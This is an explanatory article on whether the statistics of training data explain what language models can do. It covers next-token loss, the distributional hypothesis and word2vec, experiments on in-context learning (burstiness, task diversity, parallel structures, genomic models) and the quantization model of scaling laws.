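# How far the training data explains what large language models can do, including capabilities that appear suddenly

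## What it means to explain a model by its data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing (web pages, books, computer code) and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that writing well. Nobody programs in rules for translation or addition, but the finished models can do both. Large models often have abilities that smaller ones of the same design lack.

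*Distributional theories* try to derive what a model will do after training from measurable properties of its *data distribution*, such as how rare a word is or how strongly it depends on another word fifty places earlier. The data distribution is the set of probabilities with which different texts, and different continuations of a text, occur in the source of the training data. If such theories worked fully, a person could count things in a body of text and forecast a model's abilities before training it. Researchers dispute how well the theories work, partly because "the data explains it" can mean several different claims, some much easier to establish than others.

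### Next-token training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that a model receives only one-dimensional sequences of these symbols. It does not have access even to the shapes of letters.

Training repeats one step many times. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 nats if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The average penalty is called the *next-token loss*, or cross-entropy.

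This loss splits exactly into two parts. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, then

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The left side is the loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, or how unpredictable the text itself is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

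Suppose that after "she ordered a cup of" the source continues with *tea* 70 percent of the time and *coffee* 30 percent of the time, and that a model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or 0.765 nats. Of this, 0.611 is the entropy and the remaining 0.154 is the divergence. A model that matched the source's probabilities exactly would still have a loss of 0.611, because the source does not always continue with the same word. For a whole body of text, the loss is the average of such sums over all contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs.

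The split is exact, but a single prediction isn't enough to measure it. A model may give *tea* a low probability because the model is poor or because many other words could have come next, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that only human judgement could tell the two apart for a given word. Researchers therefore estimate the entropy indirectly, from the level towards which losses fall as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) puts it at about 0.317 nats per byte (roughly, per character) for web text from August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The largest models in one open family measured in that paper, with 9.7 billion weights each, had an average loss of 0.446. They therefore had between about 0.11 and 0.19 nats per byte left to learn, a wide range for a quantity that theories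 of learning try to predict.

### From contexts to meanings

The idea that patterns of occurrence carry meaning is older than neural language models. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined the distribution of a word as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs. He observed that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* share almost every environment, apart from odd sentences that contain both ("an oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name"), while *lawyer* shares far fewer with them. He concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution." Later writers often shorten this claim, known as the distributional hypothesis, to the slogan that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, but Harris denied that the structure of a language matches any independent structure of meanings one to one. Language-model papers tend to credit the hypothesis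 jointly to Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, although Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read both closely and found two distinct and in many ways divergent theories of meaning.

Harris described what a linguist could find in a collection of utterances. A prediction about a machine also requires a learning procedure. The simplest well-studied one is word2vec, a program from 2013 that assigns each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. It takes pairs of words that occurred near each other in text and raises the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For each real pair, it also draws k random pairs and lowers their dot products.

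Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out where this process should end. They wrote down the training objective for one pair of words, took its derivative with respect to the dot product, and set it to zero. The solution is

dot product = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. If two words each have frequency 0.01, they would co-occur by chance with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If they co-occur with probability 0.001 instead, the ratio is ten and their PMI is log 10, or 2.30. These three frequencies and the number of random pairs used for each real one are enough to predict the dot product before the network is trained. With five random pairs for each real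 one, it should be 2.30 − log 5 = 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69.

The derivation assumes vectors with enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own best value. Real vectors have far too few, so the learner has to compress, and the formula doesn't specify how. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) closed most of this gap by solving a close approximation of word2vec exactly. In that solution, the learner compresses a slightly different table. In its simplest form, the entry for two words is their actual rate of co-occurrence minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the average of the two rates. For the pair above, that gives 0.0009 / 0.00055, or 1.64. The learner picks up the strongest patterns (eigenvectors) of this table one at a time, strongest first. In training on two billion tokens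 of Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography.

Word2vec completed 68.0 percent of analogies correctly (man is to woman as king is to what?), and their solvable version completed 65.1 percent. Compressing their table directly, without gradual training, gave 66.3 percent, but compressing the plain PMI table gave only 8.4 percent. All four used the same text and vector length. In the plain PMI table, a pair that never occurs together scores minus infinity, and a least-squares fit is skewed toward such extreme entries, whereas in their table the same pair scores only −2. Corpus statistics therefore predicted the outcome very well, but only when combined with a correct account of how the model learns.

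Co-occurrence counts also predict the geometry of a model's representations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how many months apart they are. The eigenvectors of any table with that property are sine and cosine waves, so the two strongest patterns should place the twelve months on a circle. Years do not wrap around, so they should lie on an open curve. Both shapes appear in word vectors and in the internal activity of large language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the method to taxonomies, where co-occurrence decreases with distance on a tree.

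The proofs cover only word vectors, so for large models we know only that the theory matches the measurements. A large model also adjusts its representation of a word to fit the sentence. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which a theory of fixed word vectors does not explain.

### Three claims of rising strength

A derivation like this one lends support to a general programme, but the programme contains at least three separate claims.

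- The loss claim: statistics of the text predict a model's next-token loss and how fast it falls with more data.
- The timing claim: statistics of the text predict which capabilities a model acquires from it, and at what point in training or at what size.
- The limit claim: statistics of the text bound what a model can ever do, so that some capabilities cannot appear whatever else happens.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the loss claim. The researchers used two properties of the training text to predict how steeply the loss falls as the amount of text grows. The properties are how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The prediction agreed well with models they trained on two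 modest collections, one of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles.

The loss claim can hold while the timing claim fails, because a capability may barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in a million is the single-digit answer to a sum. On each of those tokens, a model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of log 10, or 2.30 nats, and an otherwise identical model that can add has a loss of zero. Their average losses differ by 0.0000023 nats, so predicting the loss to four decimal places wouldn't settle whether the model can add. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports a similar effect in practice, with larger models doing better than smaller ones on downstream tasks even when their pre-training losses were equal.

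The timing claim can hold even if the limit claim fails, because counts can predict when a model learns the skills in its training text without the text limiting the model to those skills. Suppose a model masters two-digit sums, then three-digit sums, then four-digit sums, in the order and at the times predicted by how often each kind occurs. The same model might go on to add forty-digit numbers that occur nowhere in the text, or learn a new skill in a later phase of training that rewards correct answers.

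To be testable, the limit claim also needs a threshold for how often a model must produce an output for that output to matter. A standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so no output is strictly impossible for it.

### Matching a distribution and learning a procedure

Addition also shows why a low loss can leave the interesting question open. Let a model see a great many correct sums of numbers below 1,000. There are a million such pairs. One way to predict them perfectly is to store a million answers. Another is to learn to add column by column and carry. On text of this kind both have a divergence of zero and exactly the same loss. Now give each of them 48,205,917 + 6,318,294. Column addition yields 54,524,211, and the stored table has no entry. (One theory of how real language models do arithmetic, the lookup-table theory, places them nearer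 to the table.)

The training loss cannot distinguish a rule from a table of memorized entries if both give the same predictions on the training data. The loss weights each context by its frequency, so a context that never occurs has weight zero, and the model's predictions there don't affect the loss. Which of the two the model learns must therefore depend on something else, such as the design of the network or the fact that a rule takes less space to store than a million entries.

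*Functional learning* is the acquisition of a procedure or fact that the model can use correctly on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The column-adder has learned addition in this sense, whereas the table has only matched a distribution, even if the match is perfect. Any claim of functional learning should specify how the inputs differ, since a model may handle longer numbers but fail when the same sum is written in words. Harris had a similar test for human speakers. Given the English words *synthetic*, *periodic* and *periodicity*, a description of how *-ic* relates to *-ity* gains support if it predicts *analyticity* before anyone has used it. Harris added that such a success shows speakers had the habit when they coined the word, but perhaps no earlier, and the same caution applies to machines.

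A *capability* is reliable success on a stated class of tasks under stated test conditions. The claim that a model can add is too vague to check unless it specifies, for example, that the model correctly adds two eight-digit numbers at least 95% of the time, in one attempt and without a calculator. The result may change if the model is allowed to write out its working or make a hundred attempts. *Emergence* is the appearance of a capability that smaller or less trained models lack, often over a narrow range of model size or training time, although researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from how they score the tests.

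Training also depends on chance, because every run starts from a random *seed*, which can vary while the text stays the same. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models that differed only in their seeds and found that their next-token predictions still differed. For the 9.7-billion-weight models, this disagreement made up about 14 percent of the loss above the entropy, assuming the entropy is at the top of its estimated range. A theory based only on the text can therefore describe the typical run, but not each individual run.

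### What "in the data" can mean

The common reply that a model's surprising ability was "in the data" doesn't explain the ability if it means only that some learner could have extracted it from the text. In that sense, every ability of a model trained only on text was in the data. Zimmerman and colleagues give the argument behind this reply in its most general form: language models receive only sequences of symbols, so patterns among symbols must be able to convey whatever the models know. The argument is sound about what is possible in principle, and it answers the claim that text could never teach such things, but it would apply equally to a model that could add and one that could not, so it can't explain why a model has that ability.

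Under narrower meanings, the claim that the data explains a model can be false. The most literal meaning is that the thing itself occurs in the text, which is too narrow even for the months of the year. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry for two months occurring together from their table of Wikipedia counts, and the resulting word vectors still placed the months on a circle in the right order. Enough other words follow the seasons to recover the calendar. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". Words with no season, such as the numbers from one to seventeen, did not restore it. A search of the edited data for "December" next to "January" would have found nothing, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model must have worked out the calendar by some means other than word statistics. *On the Emergence of Linear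 Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar, older finding, that the analogy between king and queen, man and woman survives when those pairs are removed from the text.

Pair counts can also be too crude to explain what a model learns. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* with an artificial language. Its sentences contain three-token patterns of the form BAA or ABA, where A and B each stand for a class of twenty tokens. Tokens of a class M appear only with BAA, and tokens of a class N only with ABA. Both patterns contain two As and one B, so counting which tokens occur together cannot separate M from N. A small network learned to tell A from B by step 4,000 of training, and M from N after about 39,000 steps. In a control language where every pattern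 was ABA, a network of the same design never separated M from N, even with fifteen times as much training.

Wang and colleagues conclude that once the network learns a pattern, it can treat that pattern as a new unit and track what appears around it. That may be so, but a simpler statistic would also suffice, because two As are adjacent in BAA and never in ABA. Either way, the control language gives "in the data" a definite meaning here. The phrase refers to a regularity in the text, and the ability did not appear when the researchers removed that regularity.

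## In-context learning and the uneven statistics of text

*In-context learning* means doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Suppose a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt doesn't include an instruction to name nationalities. Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from examples, and web pages rarely consist of unrelated sentences in a shared format, so it was unclear where the ability came from.

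In-context learning is now the best-documented case of a capability that depends on the training data. In small networks, researchers can make it appear or disappear by changing only the statistics of that data.

### An experiment with handwritten characters

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small networks on sequences of images and labels. Most were transformers, the design behind current large language models, in which each position can draw directly on every earlier one. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict.

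Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed in two ways. It could memorize each character's label, which the researchers call *in-weights learning*. If the character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could instead find the earlier drawing and copy the label next to it, which is in-context learning.

The researchers used two tests to distinguish in-context learning from memory. In the first, they took two characters that the network had never seen, showed it four drawings of each, labelled the characters 0 and 1 at random, and asked for the label of one more drawing. Memory could not help, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In the second, the characters had their usual labels, but the last one had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so only memory could help. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

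They mainly varied *burstiness*, the tendency of items to occur in clusters. A word that is rare overall often occurs several times in any document that contains it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the word "burstiness" as an example. In Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the first eight images. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network could not succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, every image was picked at random from the whole collection. As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning became stronger and in-weights learning weaker.

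In-context learning required many different characters as well as clusters. With 90 percent of sequences bursty, it improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. In-weights learning declined over the same range. Part of the reason is that each character appears less often when there are more of them, so looking back at the sequence helps long before memorizing does. But even after the same number of exposures to each character, networks trained on 1,600 characters were much slower to memorize them than networks trained on fewer.

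Variation in the items also helped networks learn in context. In one experiment, a character could have several labels but kept only one within each sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a document. In another, the researchers compared networks that saw one fixed image of each character with networks that saw all 20 drawings of it. The second group had a harder problem but learned better in context, which surprised the researchers. The variation had hindered memorizing more than it hindered using earlier examples in the sequence.

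In all these experiments every character was equally common, and no network kept both abilities. Large language models have both, and the words they learn from vary widely in frequency. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the probability of the item with rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the most common character accounts for about 10 percent of the images and the top ten for about 29 percent, while the character at rank 10,000 appears about once in 100,000 images. When α was 0, which makes all characters equally common, the networks learned in context and memorized nothing. When α was well above 1, they memorized the common characters and lost in-context learning, but at α = 1 they learned in context and memorized.

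Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and expect the best value to change with the training set-up. The result also depends on the scoring, which compared only the probabilities of the labels 0 and 1. When the researchers let the networks choose among all labels, those trained at α = 1 did less well, because they often gave a label that was not in the sequence.

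A sequence of examples and labels already looks a lot like a prompt. The experiment therefore identifies which statistics favour in-context learning when examples are paired with labels, but ordinary documents aren't arranged that way.

### Two accounts of learning from ordinary documents

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, began from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that has identified the text as a biography can predict it better. They assumed that each document has a hidden *concept* that governs how it continues. A model that fits such data exactly must average over the concepts:

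p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, and the last factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. Adding examples to the prompt concentrates this probability on the right concept. Suppose the right concept starts at odds of 1 to 100, and each example is four times as probable under it as under the alternatives. After five examples the odds are 4⁵ to 100, or about 10 to 1 in its favour. On this Bayesian account, the model uses the prompt to identify which of the concepts it already models applies, and learns nothing new from it.

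A prompt also differs from real documents, because biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples, the predictions still become as accurate as possible if each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. They then trained networks on an artificial language with five concepts. In-context learning appeared, but it failed when all the documents shared one concept or when tokens followed each other at random.

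Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, thought a fixed set of concepts too narrow for the range of tasks that people give to language models. In their account, a grammar of reusable operations generates text. One operation might be "name the capital of x", and another might be "do the same for several values of x". Given a prompt of countries and capitals, an ideal predictor favours the shortest way of generating it, which is to repeat one operation, even if no training document contained such a list. They prove that the total number of errors over prompts with up to n examples is at most a constant times

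R_n + D

Here D is the description length of the task, the number of grammar steps needed to express it, and R_n is the extra description length needed to repeat it for n different objects. If R_n grows more slowly than n, the error on each new example falls towards zero. Some simple grammars cannot repeat an operation on different objects, so their R_n is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on the error.

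The accounts differ most on tasks absent from training. Xie and colleagues' theorem assumes that the prompt's concept is one of the concepts that generated the training documents, and it does not apply otherwise. When they tested prompts from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. Hahn and Goyal predict that a model will succeed on a new task if the task is a short combination of operations that occur in the training text, and that longer combinations will need more examples.

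Hahn and Goyal tested this in a miniature world of 30 objects and 10 functions, each of which maps one object to another. Networks trained on documents from five hidden concepts could not do the test tasks. Networks trained on data formatted as prompts could do only the task in those prompts, applying a single function. Networks trained on documents generated by small random programs scored above chance on every group of tasks, including many that the documents did not present as tasks. When Hahn and Goyal removed the loops from the programs, in-context learning disappeared, as the theory predicts.

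The researchers also kept two of the functions from ever occurring in the same document. On most tasks, the networks combined these two almost as well as other pairs. Even the largest network could not apply one function and then the other in a single step, but the smallest could apply them in sequence when the examples included the intermediate result. The networks could therefore recombine functions for new tasks, within limits that depended on the form of the prompt.

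### How many training tasks are enough

It is hard to tell whether a language task is new. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided this problem by using arithmetic tasks whose best possible answers they could calculate. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. Each example has eight random inputs x and a result y, the dot product of w and x plus noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and predicts each result from the examples before it. The researchers trained networks on a fixed number of tasks, M, and tested them on new ones.

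Two formulas matter here. If the only possible tasks are the M in training, the best prediction uses an average of the M stored lists, each weighted by how well it fits the examples so far. This is the Bayesian account with the training tasks as the concepts. If w can be any list at all, the best method is ridge regression, which works out w from the examples alone:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the table of inputs, y now stands for the column of results, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix.

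With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the first formula and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The researchers located a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) by training the networks on more examples of the same tasks. This extra training moved the networks towards relying on the stored lists below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, which improved their performance on new tasks.

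This is a problem for a theory that equates learning with matching the data distribution. Above the threshold, the stored-list formula would have had a lower training loss than the networks but done worse on new tasks. The networks were more capable because they did not match their training distribution exactly. They can still be described as Bayesian, but only with a starting assumption that covers every possible w, which the training tasks did not supply. Blurred memories don't explain the result either. When Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored list with a cloud of nearby lists, and chose the cloud width that did best on new tasks, the networks still outperformed the modified formula.

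The threshold depended on the network and its training as well as on the data. A smaller network crossed it between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and a penalty on large weights lowered it further but made the network somewhat less accurate. Making the problem harder by doubling the length of w roughly doubled the threshold, a moderate increase given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length.

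Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the same kind of boundary in transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The transformers either memorized the training chains or generalized to new ones, and used the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs, which gives four regimes. Whether a transformer memorized or generalized depended on how many chains it was trained on. Different circuits inside the network produced these regimes through two distinct mechanisms, so in-context learning may not be a single ability with a single cause.

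None of this gives a threshold for language. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a body of web text.

### Taking patterns out of real text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues looked for the equivalent of repeated tasks in ordinary writing in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024). A *parallel structure* is a pair of phrases that follow a similar template in the same stretch of text, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, the researchers trained a small language model for one step on earlier phrases and measured how much the probability of a later phrase rose. The two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average.

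They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019, on the damaged text. In-context accuracy above chance fell by 51.1 percent on average, compared with 1.5 percent when they replaced the same number of tokens at random. The models could still do the tasks themselves, since both groups were equally accurate after a little further training on each task.

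Exact repeats accounted for only part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues damaged only the pairs that did not end in the same two tokens, accuracy still fell by 37.9 percent. The ability to copy a phrase fell by 81.8 percent, even though all the repeats were still in the text.

I̶t is less certain that parallel structures created the ability in the first place.

The models had already learned from clean text, and the random tokens appeared exactly where a parallel would have helped, so the models may have learned from the damaged text to ignore parallels. The loss was also smaller in larger models. It was about 52 percent for the model with 345 million weights and 38 percent for the one with 1.6 billion.

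Later studies have separated copying from the rest of in-context learning. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) splits burstiness into two measurable quantities: how often the first token of an earlier pair recurs, and how reliably the second token then follows it. Induction heads, which are attention heads that copy the continuation of a repeated pair, seem to need a minimum of both. The paper suggests minimums of 0.1 to 0.2 for the first quantity and 0.1 to 0.15 for the second, but calls these values speculative.

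Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models from scratch, each with a billion weights, on 41.7 billion tokens. To remove one model's incentive to copy without changing the text, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already present in the context, which excluded 31.7 percent of all tokens. By the end of training, that model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. The choice of tokens mattered, because ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps.

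The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as "Cairo" after examples of other countries and their capitals. The model with little incentive to copy scored 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6 percent. When the examples never contained the right answer, the first model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1 percent. Both learned these tasks at about the same point in training. The scores are low, and the main comparison used one random seed for each model, but the result fits what Chen and colleagues found. Exact repetition mainly teaches copying, and looser similarities between phrases can support the rest of in-context learning.

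*Contrast Matters* (2026) replaces the division into bursty and non-bursty sequences with degrees of similarity between the examples and the target in real language tasks. Similar examples encourage in-context learning, but without contrast in the context, models tend to copy labels indiscriminately.

### In-context learning from DNA

If in-context learning depends on the statistics of the training data and not on its subject, it should also appear in models never trained on language. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested this with Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every digit. They represented the digits as random DNA letters for Evo2 and as random numerals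 for Qwen3, a family of language models. They gave each model several examples of a rule and a new string to apply it to.

Both families improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. Evo2 needed many examples to succeed, and with only one it did far worse than a method that always guesses the most common output. Evo2 was best at copying and local changes, while Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on a single digit or on a summary of the whole string.

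This shows that in-context learning can arise without human language. The distribution of the data could still explain it, because DNA also has many repeats and recurring motifs, and Chan and colleagues had expected their findings to apply to other natural data. Breslow and colleagues compared finished models and did not remove those patterns from the DNA, so we don't yet know which of them matter.

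### The same data with a different network or a longer run

The experiments with altered data show that the data is a cause of in-context learning. Whether it has this effect depends on the network and on how long the network trains.

Chan and colleagues repeated their experiment with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory. They matched these networks to the transformers in depth and layer size, and tried 15 training settings for each version. No recurrent network scored above chance on data that produced in-context learning in transformers.

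Transformers do not always learn better in context, though. On one version of Xie and colleagues' artificial language, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with 28 million weights reached 95.8 percent in-context accuracy, while a transformer with 115 million weights reached 84.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the LSTM's design resembles the process that generated the data. Among the transformers, a 16-layer model was more accurate in context than a 12-layer one (84.7 percent against 81.2), even though both had the same loss on held-out text.

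Longer training can reverse the result. Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues continued the same kind of training for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning rose, peaked and then faded, while in-weights learning slowly grew and the training loss kept falling. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could always have solved the task by looking back at the context. Singh and colleagues suspect that memorizing eventually gives a slightly lower loss because matching by attention is never perfectly sharp.

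A larger number of characters or a moderate Zipf skew delayed the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it over the periods Singh and colleagues tested, but left little or no in-weights learning. Language has many rare words and a skewed distribution, which may be why nobody had reported this decline in large language models. Singh and colleagues did not test any such models.

Later work has made both the rise and the decline of in-context learning look less inevitable. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* summarizes the evidence as showing that in-context learning comes much later, or not at all, when the training data lacks bursts, rare items and variation within classes.

 

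*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) models the learning strategies as both competing with and helping one another during training. In its experiments, changing the data so that the image to be labelled exactly matched one in the context removed the rival strategy's long-run advantage, and in-context learning persisted instead of declining.

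## Sudden skills and how often the data calls for them

The next-token loss falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more text. It roughly follows a *power law*, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power (the exponent) of another. Researchers call this observed relation a *scaling law*. But individual abilities can emerge abruptly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialized coding tasks among them. One influential attempt to explain both facts starts from how often the training text calls for each skill.

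### From skill frequencies to a scaling law

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate facts and skills, which it calls *quanta*. A network has either learned a quantum or not. Knowing a country's capital might be one quantum, and continuing a numbered list another.

Rank the quanta from the most used to the least used, and let k be a quantum's rank. Michaud and colleagues assume that the share of predictions that use the quantum of rank k is

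p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks k, which makes the shares add up to 1. The shares again follow Zipf's law, with exponent α + 1. If α is 0.5, the top quantum accounts for 38 percent of predictions, the tenth for 1.2 percent and the hundredth for 0.04 percent.

In the simplest version, each prediction uses one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the prediction from b to a. Common quanta do the most to lower the average loss, so an efficient learner acquires them first. Once it has the first n, its average loss is

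L_n = a + (b − a) Σ p_k, summed over all k > n

The sum is the share of predictions that still need an unlearned quantum. Replacing it with an integral gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The excess loss is therefore proportional to n^−α. Each quantum appears suddenly, but the overall loss curve looks smooth because there are so many quanta and most have a tiny effect on the average.

To get from quanta to data, suppose a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. Among D training examples, about D × p_k use the quantum of rank k, so the rarest one the network can learn satisfies D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1),

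n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) and L − a ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

If α = 0.5 and the threshold is 100 examples, a network needs about 260,000 examples to learn the first 100 quanta, and 7.6 percent of predictions still require a quantum it lacks. With ten times as much data, it learns 10^(1/1.5), or 4.64, times as many quanta. That brings the total to 464, lowers the share to 3.6 percent, and cuts the excess loss to about 46 percent of its original value. Adding weights helps more than adding data. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights and there is enough data, ten times the weights allow ten times the quanta and cut the excess loss to 32 percent of its original value.

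*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also applies the model and points out that repeating the same text doesn't get around the limit on data, because it adds no new rare skills.

The derivation is simple and fairly robust. Michaud and colleagues tried other assumptions about a and b and still got power laws, sometimes with a small logarithmic correction. But they get a power law in the loss by assuming one in the frequencies. If that assumption held, the timing claim would be true in its purest form, and anyone who could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text could forecast when models would acquire it.

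### A test with parity puzzles

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input contained a code for one of 500 puzzles and a string of 100 random bits. Each puzzle used its own set of three bits from the string. The answer was the parity of those three bits, which is whether they included an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4.

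Small networks with a single hidden layer learned the puzzles roughly from most to least frequent. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss across puzzles followed a smooth power law. Parity suits the theory well because knowing two of the three bits doesn't help guess the answer. The experiment shows that sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve, but it doesn't show that learning language consists of such steps.

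Even here, some of the predictions were off. A puzzle ten times rarer should have taken ten times as many training steps to learn, but it took only about 6.5 times as many. The loss fell as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent of 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29. The faster learning of rare puzzles would by itself raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35, so it explains less than half of the gap. The number of puzzles learned did grow with the size of the training set about as predicted.

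### Looking for quanta in language models

Nobody has a list of the quanta in ordinary text, so the test on language models had to be indirect. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same 300 billion tokens. For the six smallest of the seven models they examined, the loss fell as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent of 0.083. If that exponent is α, the frequency of the kth most common quantum should be proportional to k^−1.083.

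To estimate those frequencies, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they computed the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so they grouped tokens by gradient and treated each group as a candidate quantum. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed.

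Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24; the prediction was −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and count this as rough agreement. It is weak support, because the theory depends on how far the exponent's magnitude exceeds 1, and −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, nearly three times the measured value. Ten times as many weights would then cut the excess loss to 58 percent of its original value instead of 83 percent. The same method gave about −1.1 on the parity puzzles, where the researchers had set the exponent to −1.4.

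Losses on single tokens fit the simplest version of the theory poorly. A few tokens became predictable abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics, calling a prediction *monogenic* if it depends on one quantum and *polygenic* if it depends on several, which a model may acquire at different sizes.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) deliberately produced a polygenic case. Their networks had to combine two parities into an answer that is 0 only when both parities are 1. On one such task, the loss leveled off at about half a bit before dropping again. Half a bit is exactly the average loss expected from a network that knows only one parity, because the answer is certain if that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 if it is 1.

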